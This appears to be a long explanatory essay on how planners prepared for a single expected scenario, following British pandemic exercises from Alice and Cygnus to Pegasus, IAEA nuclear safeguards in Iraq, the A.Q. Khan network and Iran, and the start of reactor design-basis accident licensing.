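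The American plans did not solve the problem of testing. In 2019 federal officials held a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, in which an imagined influenza pandemic began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. In February 2020 the CDC sent out faulty coronavirus test kits, and for several weeks most American laboratories could not test for the virus.

### Exercises that found the gaps

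British officials had found many of these weaknesses in their own exercises. In June 2003, soon after the country confirmed its SARS case, participants in Exercise Shipshape stressed the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. That December, a similar exercise in Northern Ireland led to a call for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread.

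Exercise Alice, in February 2016, came closest to COVID-19. Health officials met in London to work through a hypothetical MERS outbreak in England. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The officials asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed isolating people in hotels, whether isolation should be compulsory, and what to do about people who had been exposed but had no symptoms.

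They agreed on twelve actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. Staff did not complete the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. The department had paused a separate project on quarantine in East Asia because it had other priorities.

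Exercise Cygnus, held eight months later, was far larger and dealt with influenza. More than 950 people took part over three days, including officials from the health department, 12 other government departments and the devolved governments. The exercise started in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. By then it was too late to practise stopping the virus early, so the exercise tested only the part of the response that planners already expected to need.

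Even on those terms, participants concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes organisations that planned separately and did not understand what would happen if half the population fell ill. Staff also had to find their instructions in many different documents. The 2011 strategy was meant to bring these together, but officials had published it alongside at least eight other documents. Hallett adds that some participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

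Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, at a committee where Theresa May, then prime minister, called pandemic influenza the greatest risk the country faced. They asked for planning scenarios that covered pandemics with different characteristics. They also asked officials to consider more radical measures against transmission, and whether people outside essential services should stay at home. These requests addressed much of what the influenza scenario had left out. But officials included none of them when a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up its programme two months later.

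The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. The board never updated the 2011 strategy, and Welsh officials had delayed some of their own work to wait for that update.

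Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay, because in April 2018 ministers were already allowing another year for work that should have been finished by then. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that the operation had also helped, because the government hired about 15,000 people whom it could later move to the pandemic response. Officials had learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. These preparations may well have made the response easier, but they did nothing to create a testing system.

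The exercises also reached too few people. Only 8 of England and Wales's 42 local resilience forums, in which emergency services and councils plan together, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said councils would have changed their plans if they had known quarantine might matter.

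Together, the two exercises covered most of what happened in 2020. In Alice, officials practised tracing and isolating people with a coronavirus, and in Cygnus they practised managing a disease that had spread everywhere. According to Hallett, nobody at the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

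### Lack of foresight or lack of staff

Witnesses gave two main explanations for having only one pandemic scenario: COVID-19 was a "black swan", and, according to Katharine Hammond of the Cabinet Office, her staff had no capacity for more. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because a staff shortage is a reason to leave out scenarios that planners know about. If nobody could have imagined a pandemic like COVID-19, planners would have missed it even with more staff.

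Good evidence against the black swan claim dates from before 2020. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, warned against assuming that SARS would not return or that health workers could control it if it did. He asked for laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. In 2017 WHO listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research. The following year it added "Disease X", a stand-in for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

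WHO left influenza off its list because vaccines for it already existed, so its absence is not evidence that experts considered a coronavirus the greater threat. Experts across the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale danger to health, and Hallett agrees that it still is. SARS and MERS had died out or stayed limited, so it was reasonable to rank a coronavirus pandemic below an influenza one. Hallett's criticism is only that there was no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic at all, which that ranking did not justify.

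Hammond's explanation is harder to dismiss. Her small team handled one emergency after another from 2016 onwards, and each additional scenario would have needed expert advice, estimates and regular updates. But a third scenario, for a new respiratory disease that spread as widely as influenza, would have been enough to cover the gap. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that a ready-made response to every possible disease was impossible, but that some capabilities are useful against many of them.

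The greater expense would have been the laboratories and contact tracers themselves, which cost money every year, even without a pandemic. Hallett thinks they would plainly have been worth it, though she was writing after the event. A rough calculation supports her. COVID-19 will cost the British government an estimated £376 billion in extra spending. If better preparation could save a tenth of that in a future pandemic, and the chance of one is 3% a year, it would be worth spending about £1.1 billion a year on preparation, before counting any lives saved. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right share, but officials could have made a similar calculation before 2020 with their own figures.

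### What influenza planning supplied

Some of the preparation for influenza helped against the coronavirus. Britain had stockpiled protective equipment, and Wormald said the country as a whole never ran out, although some places did and their staff had to use the wrong kind. Hancock said it was hard to get supplies out of the stockpile quickly.

Officials had also drafted an influenza bill after Cygnus, which gave them a starting point for the emergency law that Parliament passed in March 2020. They had done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. The health department's influenza modelling group, which already included many of the country's epidemic modellers, began advising on the coronavirus.

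Masks, legal powers and modellers are useful against many diseases, so they could also be used against COVID-19. Planners had little to offer on measures that the influenza scenario had given them no reason to prepare, especially mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The government had to build a national test and trace system from nothing during the pandemic. Hallett wants ministers to keep its main parts so that they can restore it quickly.

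### Planning by route of transmission

Health agencies have since looked for a broader basis for their plans. *Q&A Pandemic Preparedness*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), notes that most countries have an influenza plan because the virus is so common. In 2023 WHO launched the Preparedness and Resilience for Emerging Threats programme, which encourages countries to plan for groups of diseases that spread in the same way. The first module covers respiratory infections, and others will follow on groups such as viruses carried by insects, according to WHO's *Pandemic planning*.

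The British government adopted the idea in March 2026, when it replaced its 2011 strategy with the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). The new strategy distinguishes five routes of transmission: through the air, through the mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through living carriers such as mosquitoes. The route largely determines which measures will work. Masks can slow a respiratory virus, for example, but a disease in drinking water requires action at the source.

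Grouping diseases by how they spread would not have been enough in 2020, however. Influenza, SARS and COVID-19 are all mainly respiratory, but they differed in how easily they spread, how many patients they killed and whether people without symptoms passed them on. Planners who wrote one respiratory plan around one severe disease could repeat the mistake of preparing for a single scenario. The official worst case is still a respiratory pandemic that makes half the population ill and kills 840,000 people, which is close to the 2019 figure for influenza. The government now states that this assumes no countermeasures.

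Other parts of the new strategy deal more directly with Hallett's criticisms. In its plan for England, the UK Government (2026) promises contact tracing that can expand, diagnostic tests for the whole population if necessary, and more evidence on measures such as restrictions on contact. Departments will have to estimate the cost of their response plans in advance. Ministers intend to draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", which the trade magazine National Health Executive describes as a set of legal options for different diseases. The government has set aside about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period, and a separate £250 million in this Parliament for a biosecurity centre in Essex, which should be fully open by 2038.

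Much of this has yet to be delivered. The strategy is a programme for building capabilities by 2030, and officials say it is not a pandemic response plan. They first drafted a response plan for respiratory diseases, and planned to begin adapting it to the other four transmission routes in 2026.

They tested that draft in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in British history. The health minister Ashley Dalton (2025) told Parliament that it involved every government department and the devolved governments, with exercise days on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Players worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease in turn, so unlike the players in Cygnus, they had a chance to stop it. Organisers deliberately chose an unfamiliar threat, which the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) identifies as a new enterovirus,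 from the group that includes polio. The exercise covered only one disease, though the department expects the lessons to apply to others.

Early findings showed that people needed clearer guidance on who makes which decisions, especially at local level. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase on recovery would follow that summer (Hansard, 2026). Hallett recommended a national exercise at least every three years, which would mean another by late 2028. The government has promised to publish its full report on Pegasus in winter 2026. If it does, councils can read the findings about a year after the exercise, whereas they waited more than six years to learn that Alice had taken place.

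## Inspecting what states declare: nuclear safeguards, Iraq and the A.Q. Khan network

British planners treated one disease as representative of all pandemics. The diplomats who designed nuclear inspections around 1970 also concentrated on one scenario, in which a government secretly removes material from a nuclear site it has declared. Iraq ran a weapons programme in buildings it had never declared. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan then sold equipment for making bomb material through a network of private firms.

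### How inspectors check a declaration

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, an isotope of uranium. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90%. Enrichment plants raise this percentage, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel.

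Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers must accept IAEA safeguards. A committee of IAEA member states negotiated the model for these inspections in 1970 and 1971, published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) and usually called INFCIRC/153. According to a history by American government laboratories, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the negotiators thought the main obstacle to making a bomb was obtaining the nuclear material. They therefore designed a system to track that material, much as an accountant tracks money.

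The state starts by setting up a national accounting system, sending the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and describing the design of each plant. Operators divide their plants into areas where they can measure everything that enters and leaves, and they record each delivery, shipment and loss.

Inspectors then take the amount of material present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there at the end. Suppose a store held 100 kilograms of plutonium in January, received 40 and shipped 35. The records would show 105 kilograms. If inspectors measured 104.6 in December, the 0.4 kilogram difference would be "material unaccounted for", and they would ask whether measurement error could explain it. Inspectors weigh containers and take samples themselves, so they don't have to rely on the operator's figures.

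Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An inspector who finds a container's seal intact has less need to measure the contents again. A camera above a fuel pond will show whether anyone has lifted fuel out. The IAEA treats these devices as a complement to accounting. Its technical conclusion for each area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy of that figure.

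All this begins with the state's own list. An auditor can check a ledger against the cash in a safe, but will not find a second safe that the ledger leaves out. Safeguards experts therefore distinguish a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accounted for, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out. (Governments that rely on AI developers to report on their own models face the same difficulty.)

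On paper, the 1972 agreement covered both. It gave the IAEA the right and obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. But the detailed procedures were mostly for checking correctness. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared plants, and the IAEA could request only the minimum information it needed. These limits were a compromise between member states that disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be.

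### Quantities, deadlines and measurement error

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA had to decide how much missing material they should be able to detect and how soon. It uses the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figures for this quantity allow for material lost during manufacture.

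| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon components | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium outside used fuel | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) outside used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
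| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Conversion times assume that a state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that, on this assumption, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The monthly goal doesn't meet this standard for metal, because a well-prepared state could turn the metal into weapon components before the next inspection. The IAEA now tailors inspections more closely to each state, so their frequency varies.

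The quantities are also open to dispute. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) says people often mistake a significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

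At a large plant, measurement error can exceed these quantities. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out the consequences for a reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. It would handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing roughly 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. If the annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 75 kilograms, an apparent loss of 50 kilograms could easily be measurement error. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, with false alarms in only 5% of the years without one, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error. That is nearly 250 kilograms, or about 30 significant quantities.

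Japan had a real discrepancy at an older plant, Tokai. In January 2003 officials announced that the plutonium measured there since 1977 was 206 kilograms less than expected, about 3% of the total. They later attributed most of the difference to losses into waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates of how much plutonium had arrived in the fuel. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, more than seven significant quantities. Nobody found evidence of theft. Operators can reduce the uncertainty by balancing their accounts more often, but at plants of this size inspectors also depend heavily on seals, cameras and monitoring of the process.

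Rosenthal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system succeeded at its original task, reporting no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT agreement. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because inspectors could have missed a small diversion. The same result would also be expected if governments that wanted a bomb chose to work at sites the inspectors did not visit.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

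Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and by 1990 inspectors were visiting its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), a former chief inspector, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these areas occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium, enriching uranium and developing a component that starts a nuclear explosion. Iraq also had larger plants elsewhere, some of them unfinished. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

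Even then it took them several months. On 18 April Iraq declared that it had nothing to report, and nine days later it admitted to having some material and facilities. The first team arrived in May and found bombed buildings that Iraqi staff had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far larger than such a factory would need.

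At least one government had suspected Tarmiya before the war, and officials had told the team to look there for signs of enrichment by centrifuge. The Iraqis had instead installed calutrons, large machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Some people thought calutrons were obsolete because the United States had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them for a more economical method. But a government that wants only a few bombs can tolerate an expensive process, and Thorne advised inspectors not to discount any possibility.

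In June, guards refused to let a second team into a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July. Eleven days later, the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement (*Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations*, IAEA, 1991).

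Accounts of the hidden uranium differ. Thorne writes that Iraq disclosed nearly 400 tonnes it had never reported, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared its uranium concentrate from Niger and Portugal, and had secretly produced more than 100 tonnes of its own. They wrote 18 years after Thorne, with the IAEA's consolidated findings available, so their account of the imports is probably more reliable. In both accounts, Iraq had a large amount of uranium that inspectors had not known about.

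As part of the secret work, Iraqi staff made fuel from undeclared uranium, irradiated it in an inspected reactor and extracted plutonium from it. Inspectors later removed about six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. An accounting system designed to detect the loss of kilograms was unlikely to reveal such a small amount.

Iraq had also planned to divert declared material. In 1995 it admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 interrupted the work. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, so the negotiators of 1971 had been right to guard against diversion, though diversion was only one of Iraq's routes to a bomb.

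### The agreement or its practice

Experts disagreed about whether the 1972 agreement had prevented inspectors from finding the programme or the IAEA had interpreted its powers too narrowly. A decade earlier, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Americans who had worked as inspectors had already said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq declared. Defenders of the agreement pointed to its opening paragraphs, which covered all nuclear material.

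There is good evidence that the written safeguards rules were themselves at fault. A state did not have to report factories that made centrifuges if they contained no nuclear material. Under the standard arrangements, it did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Several of Iraq's largest sites had not reached that point, so Iraq had no firm obligation to declare them. Exporting countries reported shipments of nuclear material but not of equipment, which Iraq had bought in large amounts.

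The IAEA had also not used some of its powers. It could request a "special inspection" beyond the agreed points, but officials had come to see such a request as confrontational and thought it required compelling evidence. They rarely rechecked the design of existing plants and did not systematically review public information about a country. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that officials may have assumed national intelligence services would tell them about any secret site. In the year before the war, governments were intercepting parts for Iraq's centrifuges, but they gave the IAEA no evidence it could use to choose a site to inspect.

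North Korea soon provided a partial test. Inspectors arrived there in 1992 under an agreement based on the same model, but this time they looked for what the country had not declared. They wiped surfaces for traces of plutonium and found signs that North Korea had separated it several times, not once as its officials claimed. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two disguised structures that appeared to be nuclear waste stores. When North Korea refused access to them, the IAEA's director-general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council.

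So inspectors could achieve much more under the existing text than they had in Iraq. But here the suspicious activity was at or next to a declared site, an intelligence service had decided to help, and the inspectors still never gained access to the two structures. Better practice might have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, but even with a tip about Tarmiya, the IAEA would have struggled to justify a special inspection there. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both text and practice, but the text more, which fits these cases.

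### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA closed one gap in 1992, when its board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The agency needed new legal authority for wider powers, and in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to accept.

Under the protocol, a state reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. The report covers research and centrifuge manufacturing even where there is no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on the site of a declared plant, often at a few hours' notice, so Iraq could not have kept them out of three-quarters of Tuwaitha. They can also ask to visit other places in the country to resolve a question, and take samples there.

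The protocol gives governments that accept it a way to show they are hiding nothing. South Africa showed the value of such openness before the protocol existed. It joined the NPT in 1991 and let inspectors visit any location they considered necessary. Their questions about an abandoned test shaft and a disused laboratory contributed to its decision to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

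A government with something to hide can decline to sign, and states limited what the protocol would cover. The IAEA had proposed that they report both imports and exports of equipment, so that it could compare the two. The final text requires states to report only exports routinely, and it does not provide for systematic verification. The list covers equipment made specifically for nuclear use and leaves out "dual-use" goods, such as machine tools and special metals, which ordinary factories also buy. A network trading in such goods had already sold centrifuge parts to Iran.

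### From buying to selling

Khan worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for British, German and Dutch power stations. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan wanted its own. Khan was soon running Pakistan's enrichment programme at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

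Pakistan could not buy an enrichment plant, so its agents bought components. They ordered valves, special steel and electrical equipment from many European firms, often through front companies and with false descriptions of how the goods would be used. By the 1980s Khan had a working plant, a list of willing suppliers and more parts than he needed, so he could make money by exporting parts instead of importing them.

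Iran was Khan's first known customer. In 1987 its officials met intermediaries in Dubai and bought centrifuge drawings and sample components. In the mid-1990s they bought parts for about 500 more machines. Another of Khan's representatives offered Iraq a bomb design and help with centrifuges in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. In 1995 inspectors found a memo about the offer and asked Pakistan about it. Pakistan dismissed it as a fraud, and the inquiry stopped.

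*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes an apparent barter of North Korean missiles for Pakistani enrichment technology. Pakistan needed missiles and was short of foreign currency, while North Korea had agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production. Unnamed officials told reporters that the missile part of the exchange began as early as 1993. In April 1998 Pakistan tested its version of a North Korean missile, and that year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending blueprints and centrifuge components to North Korea. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president from 2001 to 2008, later wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges.

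Libya wanted a complete programme. From 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. It also obtained uranium gas to feed them and drawings for a nuclear weapon.

Khan's laboratory could not make parts for 10,000 machines, so the network set up production in other countries. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for a Malaysian engineering company to make precision components, supervised by a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and electrical equipment, and a South African firm built the pipework. The main hub was Dubai, where customs officers asked few questions about goods in transit.

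Tinner's family was also giving information to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In October 2003 American and British officials learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying Malaysian components from Dubai to Libya. At Germany's request, the owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed another container, which reached Libya. The Libyans reported it in March 2004. Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March 2003, and in December 2003 it renounced its weapons programme. It then gave inspectors documents and equipment that exposed much of the network.

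### Trade outside the suppliers' club

Export controls were supposed to stop this kind of trade. In the 1970s, governments of countries that made nuclear equipment had agreed on lists of goods they would sell only under safeguards. India's 1974 test led them to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and after Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered, they added a list of dual-use goods. The arrangement was based on the assumption that a country seeking a bomb would have to buy from one of these countries.

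Braun and Chyba call sales or thefts from these established suppliers "first-tier" proliferation. In second-tier proliferation, developing countries with different strengths trade with one another. By 2004 these newer suppliers had advanced technology to sell and were not cautious about selling it, though as late as 1990 an expert could reasonably have argued otherwise on both points.

Export controls failed in stages. Pakistan first obtained designs and parts from Europe, when export rules were weaker. Once it had learned to make centrifuges, it could pass on that knowledge without a European export licence. It could also trade the knowledge for missiles, which left few payments to trace. Private intermediaries then placed orders in countries such as Malaysia, which had no strict nuclear export controls. German licensing officials might see a Malaysian company's order for a lathe, but not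 the centrifuge part that was later shipped from Malaysia to Dubai.

Safeguards were no better suited to the problem. Most of the network's goods were metal parts and drawings, which nuclear material accounts do not cover. Inspectors could have found the results in Iran and Libya, both NPT members, but neither country was then implementing the Additional Protocol. Iran had also not accepted the 1992 rule on early notification. When an opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, Iran could therefore argue that it had not yet been obliged to declare the plant.

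Braun and Chyba predicted that such "proliferation rings", if unchecked, would eventually make export controls irrelevant, because members could manufacture everything among themselves. They supported continued work to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, but wanted governments to pay more attention to why states seek weapons, including regional security and prestige. North Korea's help in building a Syrian reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007, further supports their warning about second-tier trade. But their prediction about export controls looks too strong for Khan's own network, which still relied on European engineers, machine tools and high-grade metals. Controls on those goods could slow the network even if they could not stop it.

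### Warnings that governments set aside

Several governments knew about Khan long before 2003 and had different reasons for not stopping him, so the problem was not simply that planners had failed to imagine a private seller.

Dutch authorities became suspicious of Khan in 1975 and moved him to less sensitive work. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister then and later became prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. Lubbers was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and the CIA has not confirmed his account.

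American policy towards Pakistan is better documented. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. In 1981 it agreed on a new aid package worth $3.2 billion. From 1986 to 1989, American presidents certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, as Congress required for aid to continue. President George H.W. Bush declined to certify this in 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan.

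These decisions concerned Pakistan's purchases, and officials were slower to understand that Khan was also selling. But by the spring of 2000, according to Robin Butler's official review of 2004, British intelligence knew that he was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. British and American officials then had to choose between stopping shipments at once and watching long enough to identify the whole network. Waiting probably helped them expose more of it, but also gave Khan's customers three more years to receive goods.

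Action was harder because Pakistan had never joined the NPT. It had no duty to declare Kahuta or let inspectors in, and the treaty's export restrictions did not bind it. The IAEA could not have treated centrifuge production there as a safeguards violation.

Nobody outside Pakistan has established how far its government was involved. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without authorisation. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. In 2008 Khan withdrew part of his confession and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. He had reasons to lie on both occasions. State involvement seems most likely in the North Korean trade, because Pakistan's armed forces received the missiles. The Libyan sales look more like a business because they involved private workshops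 and large commissions, though Khan used the products and reputation of a state laboratory.

The IAEA and the export licensing offices were designed for other scenarios. A few governments had much of the relevant information but put the war in Afghanistan or further intelligence gathering ahead of acting on it. Wider mandates would have helped the IAEA and the licensing offices, but would not have changed those governments' choices.

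### Resolution 1540 and interdiction

The Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including countries outside the NPT. States must not help private groups or individuals obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must have laws that punish anyone who tries. They must also secure sensitive materials and control exports, transit, brokering and finance. These duties apply to places like Dubai and Malaysia, which had been useful to Khan because they were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

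The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have reported on their laws, but the committee that reads these reports has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A law may have little effect if a country has few trained customs officers. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority, so if Pakistan's leaders approved the barter with North Korea, the provisions aimed at non-state actors would not have applied, although the duty to control exports would have.

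President George W. Bush had already announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. More than 100 countries now support it, promising to share intelligence and stop suspicious cargoes where their laws allow. The initiative gave them no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas, so they usually need permission from the country where a ship is registered. The United States has agreements with Panama, Liberia and other large registries to get it quickly. China has not joined the initiative.

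American officials cited the *BBC China* as an early success for the Proliferation Security Initiative. Other officials later said that the operation had begun separately and would have happened anyway. The seizure depended on an informer inside the network and a cooperative shipowner. It shows that governments can intercept a shipment when they have precise information, but they cannot expect to have that for most shipments.

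Suppliers also adopted "catch-all" controls, which some countries already had and which the Nuclear Suppliers Group added to its guidelines in 2004. These require an exporter to apply for a licence for unlisted goods if it knows, or officials have told it, that a buyer may use them in a nuclear weapons programme. This addresses a weakness of lists, since a buyer can choose a slightly inferior part just outside the specification. But the controls still depend on someone knowing what the part is for. The Malaysian company said it had believed its components were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010.

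### Inspections and procurement in 2025 and 2026

Most countries now accept more inspection than the 1972 agreement required. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's board in June that the agency had reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For another 63 that have the protocol, the agency is still evaluating the evidence. Inspectors therefore give far more attention than they did in 1990 to whether states' declarations are complete, but for many countries they cannot yet confirm it.

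Iran is the most serious case. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. That November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that September, but by mid-November Iran had still not let them into the sites bombed in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

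The IAEA has been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which it would normally check every month. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured the material before the war, but they do not know what has happened to it since.

Inspectors know even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United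 States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting that month. Whichever side is right about the cause of the impasse, the system that the diplomats of 1971 designed depends on states continuing to admit inspectors, and its designers did not plan for a war in which other members bombed the sites under inspection.

Illicit procurement also continues, nearly fifty years after Khan's agents began ordering parts in Europe. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a group of Pakistani companies, some of them for supplying nuclear activities outside safeguards. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that forbid the supply of enrichment equipment to Iran, but Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force.

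Monitoring of North Korea's purchases has weakened. For years a UN panel of experts published the names of the country's front companies, ships and intermediaries. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate and cannot require other governments to answer its questions.

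## Safety limits drawn at a chosen accident: reactors from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

Reactor regulators decided which accidents a power plant must be able to survive, much as the designers of the safeguards system had inspectors look for the kind of cheating they expected. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island overheated because a valve had stuck open, even though its emergency pumps were large enough for a broken main pipe. In 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi plant could use only one of its 13 backup generators after a tsunami.

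### Licensing against a list of accidents

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the products of fission continue to decay. This heat is about 7% of full power at first and about 0.5% after a day. In a large reactor, that is enough to boil away the water and melt the fuel, so operators must keep cooling the core for a long time after any accident.

To get a licence, a company has to show that it could do this in a set of design-basis accidents. Its engineers start from a list of events, such as a broken pipe, a stopped pump or an earthquake of a given strength, and then assume further failures. The nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford described the rule they follow in *Supplemental View*, a comment attached to the official inquiry into Three Mile Island. They assume that one component fails and starts the accident, that the plant loses either its outside or its internal power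 supply, and that the active component whose loss would do the most harm also fails. Engineers call this the "single-failure criterion", although Pigford counted at least three failures in it.

When the engineers calculate whether the core stays cool, they may rely only on equipment classed as "safety-related", which must meet the strictest standards of quality and testing. In an American water-cooled reactor, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle.

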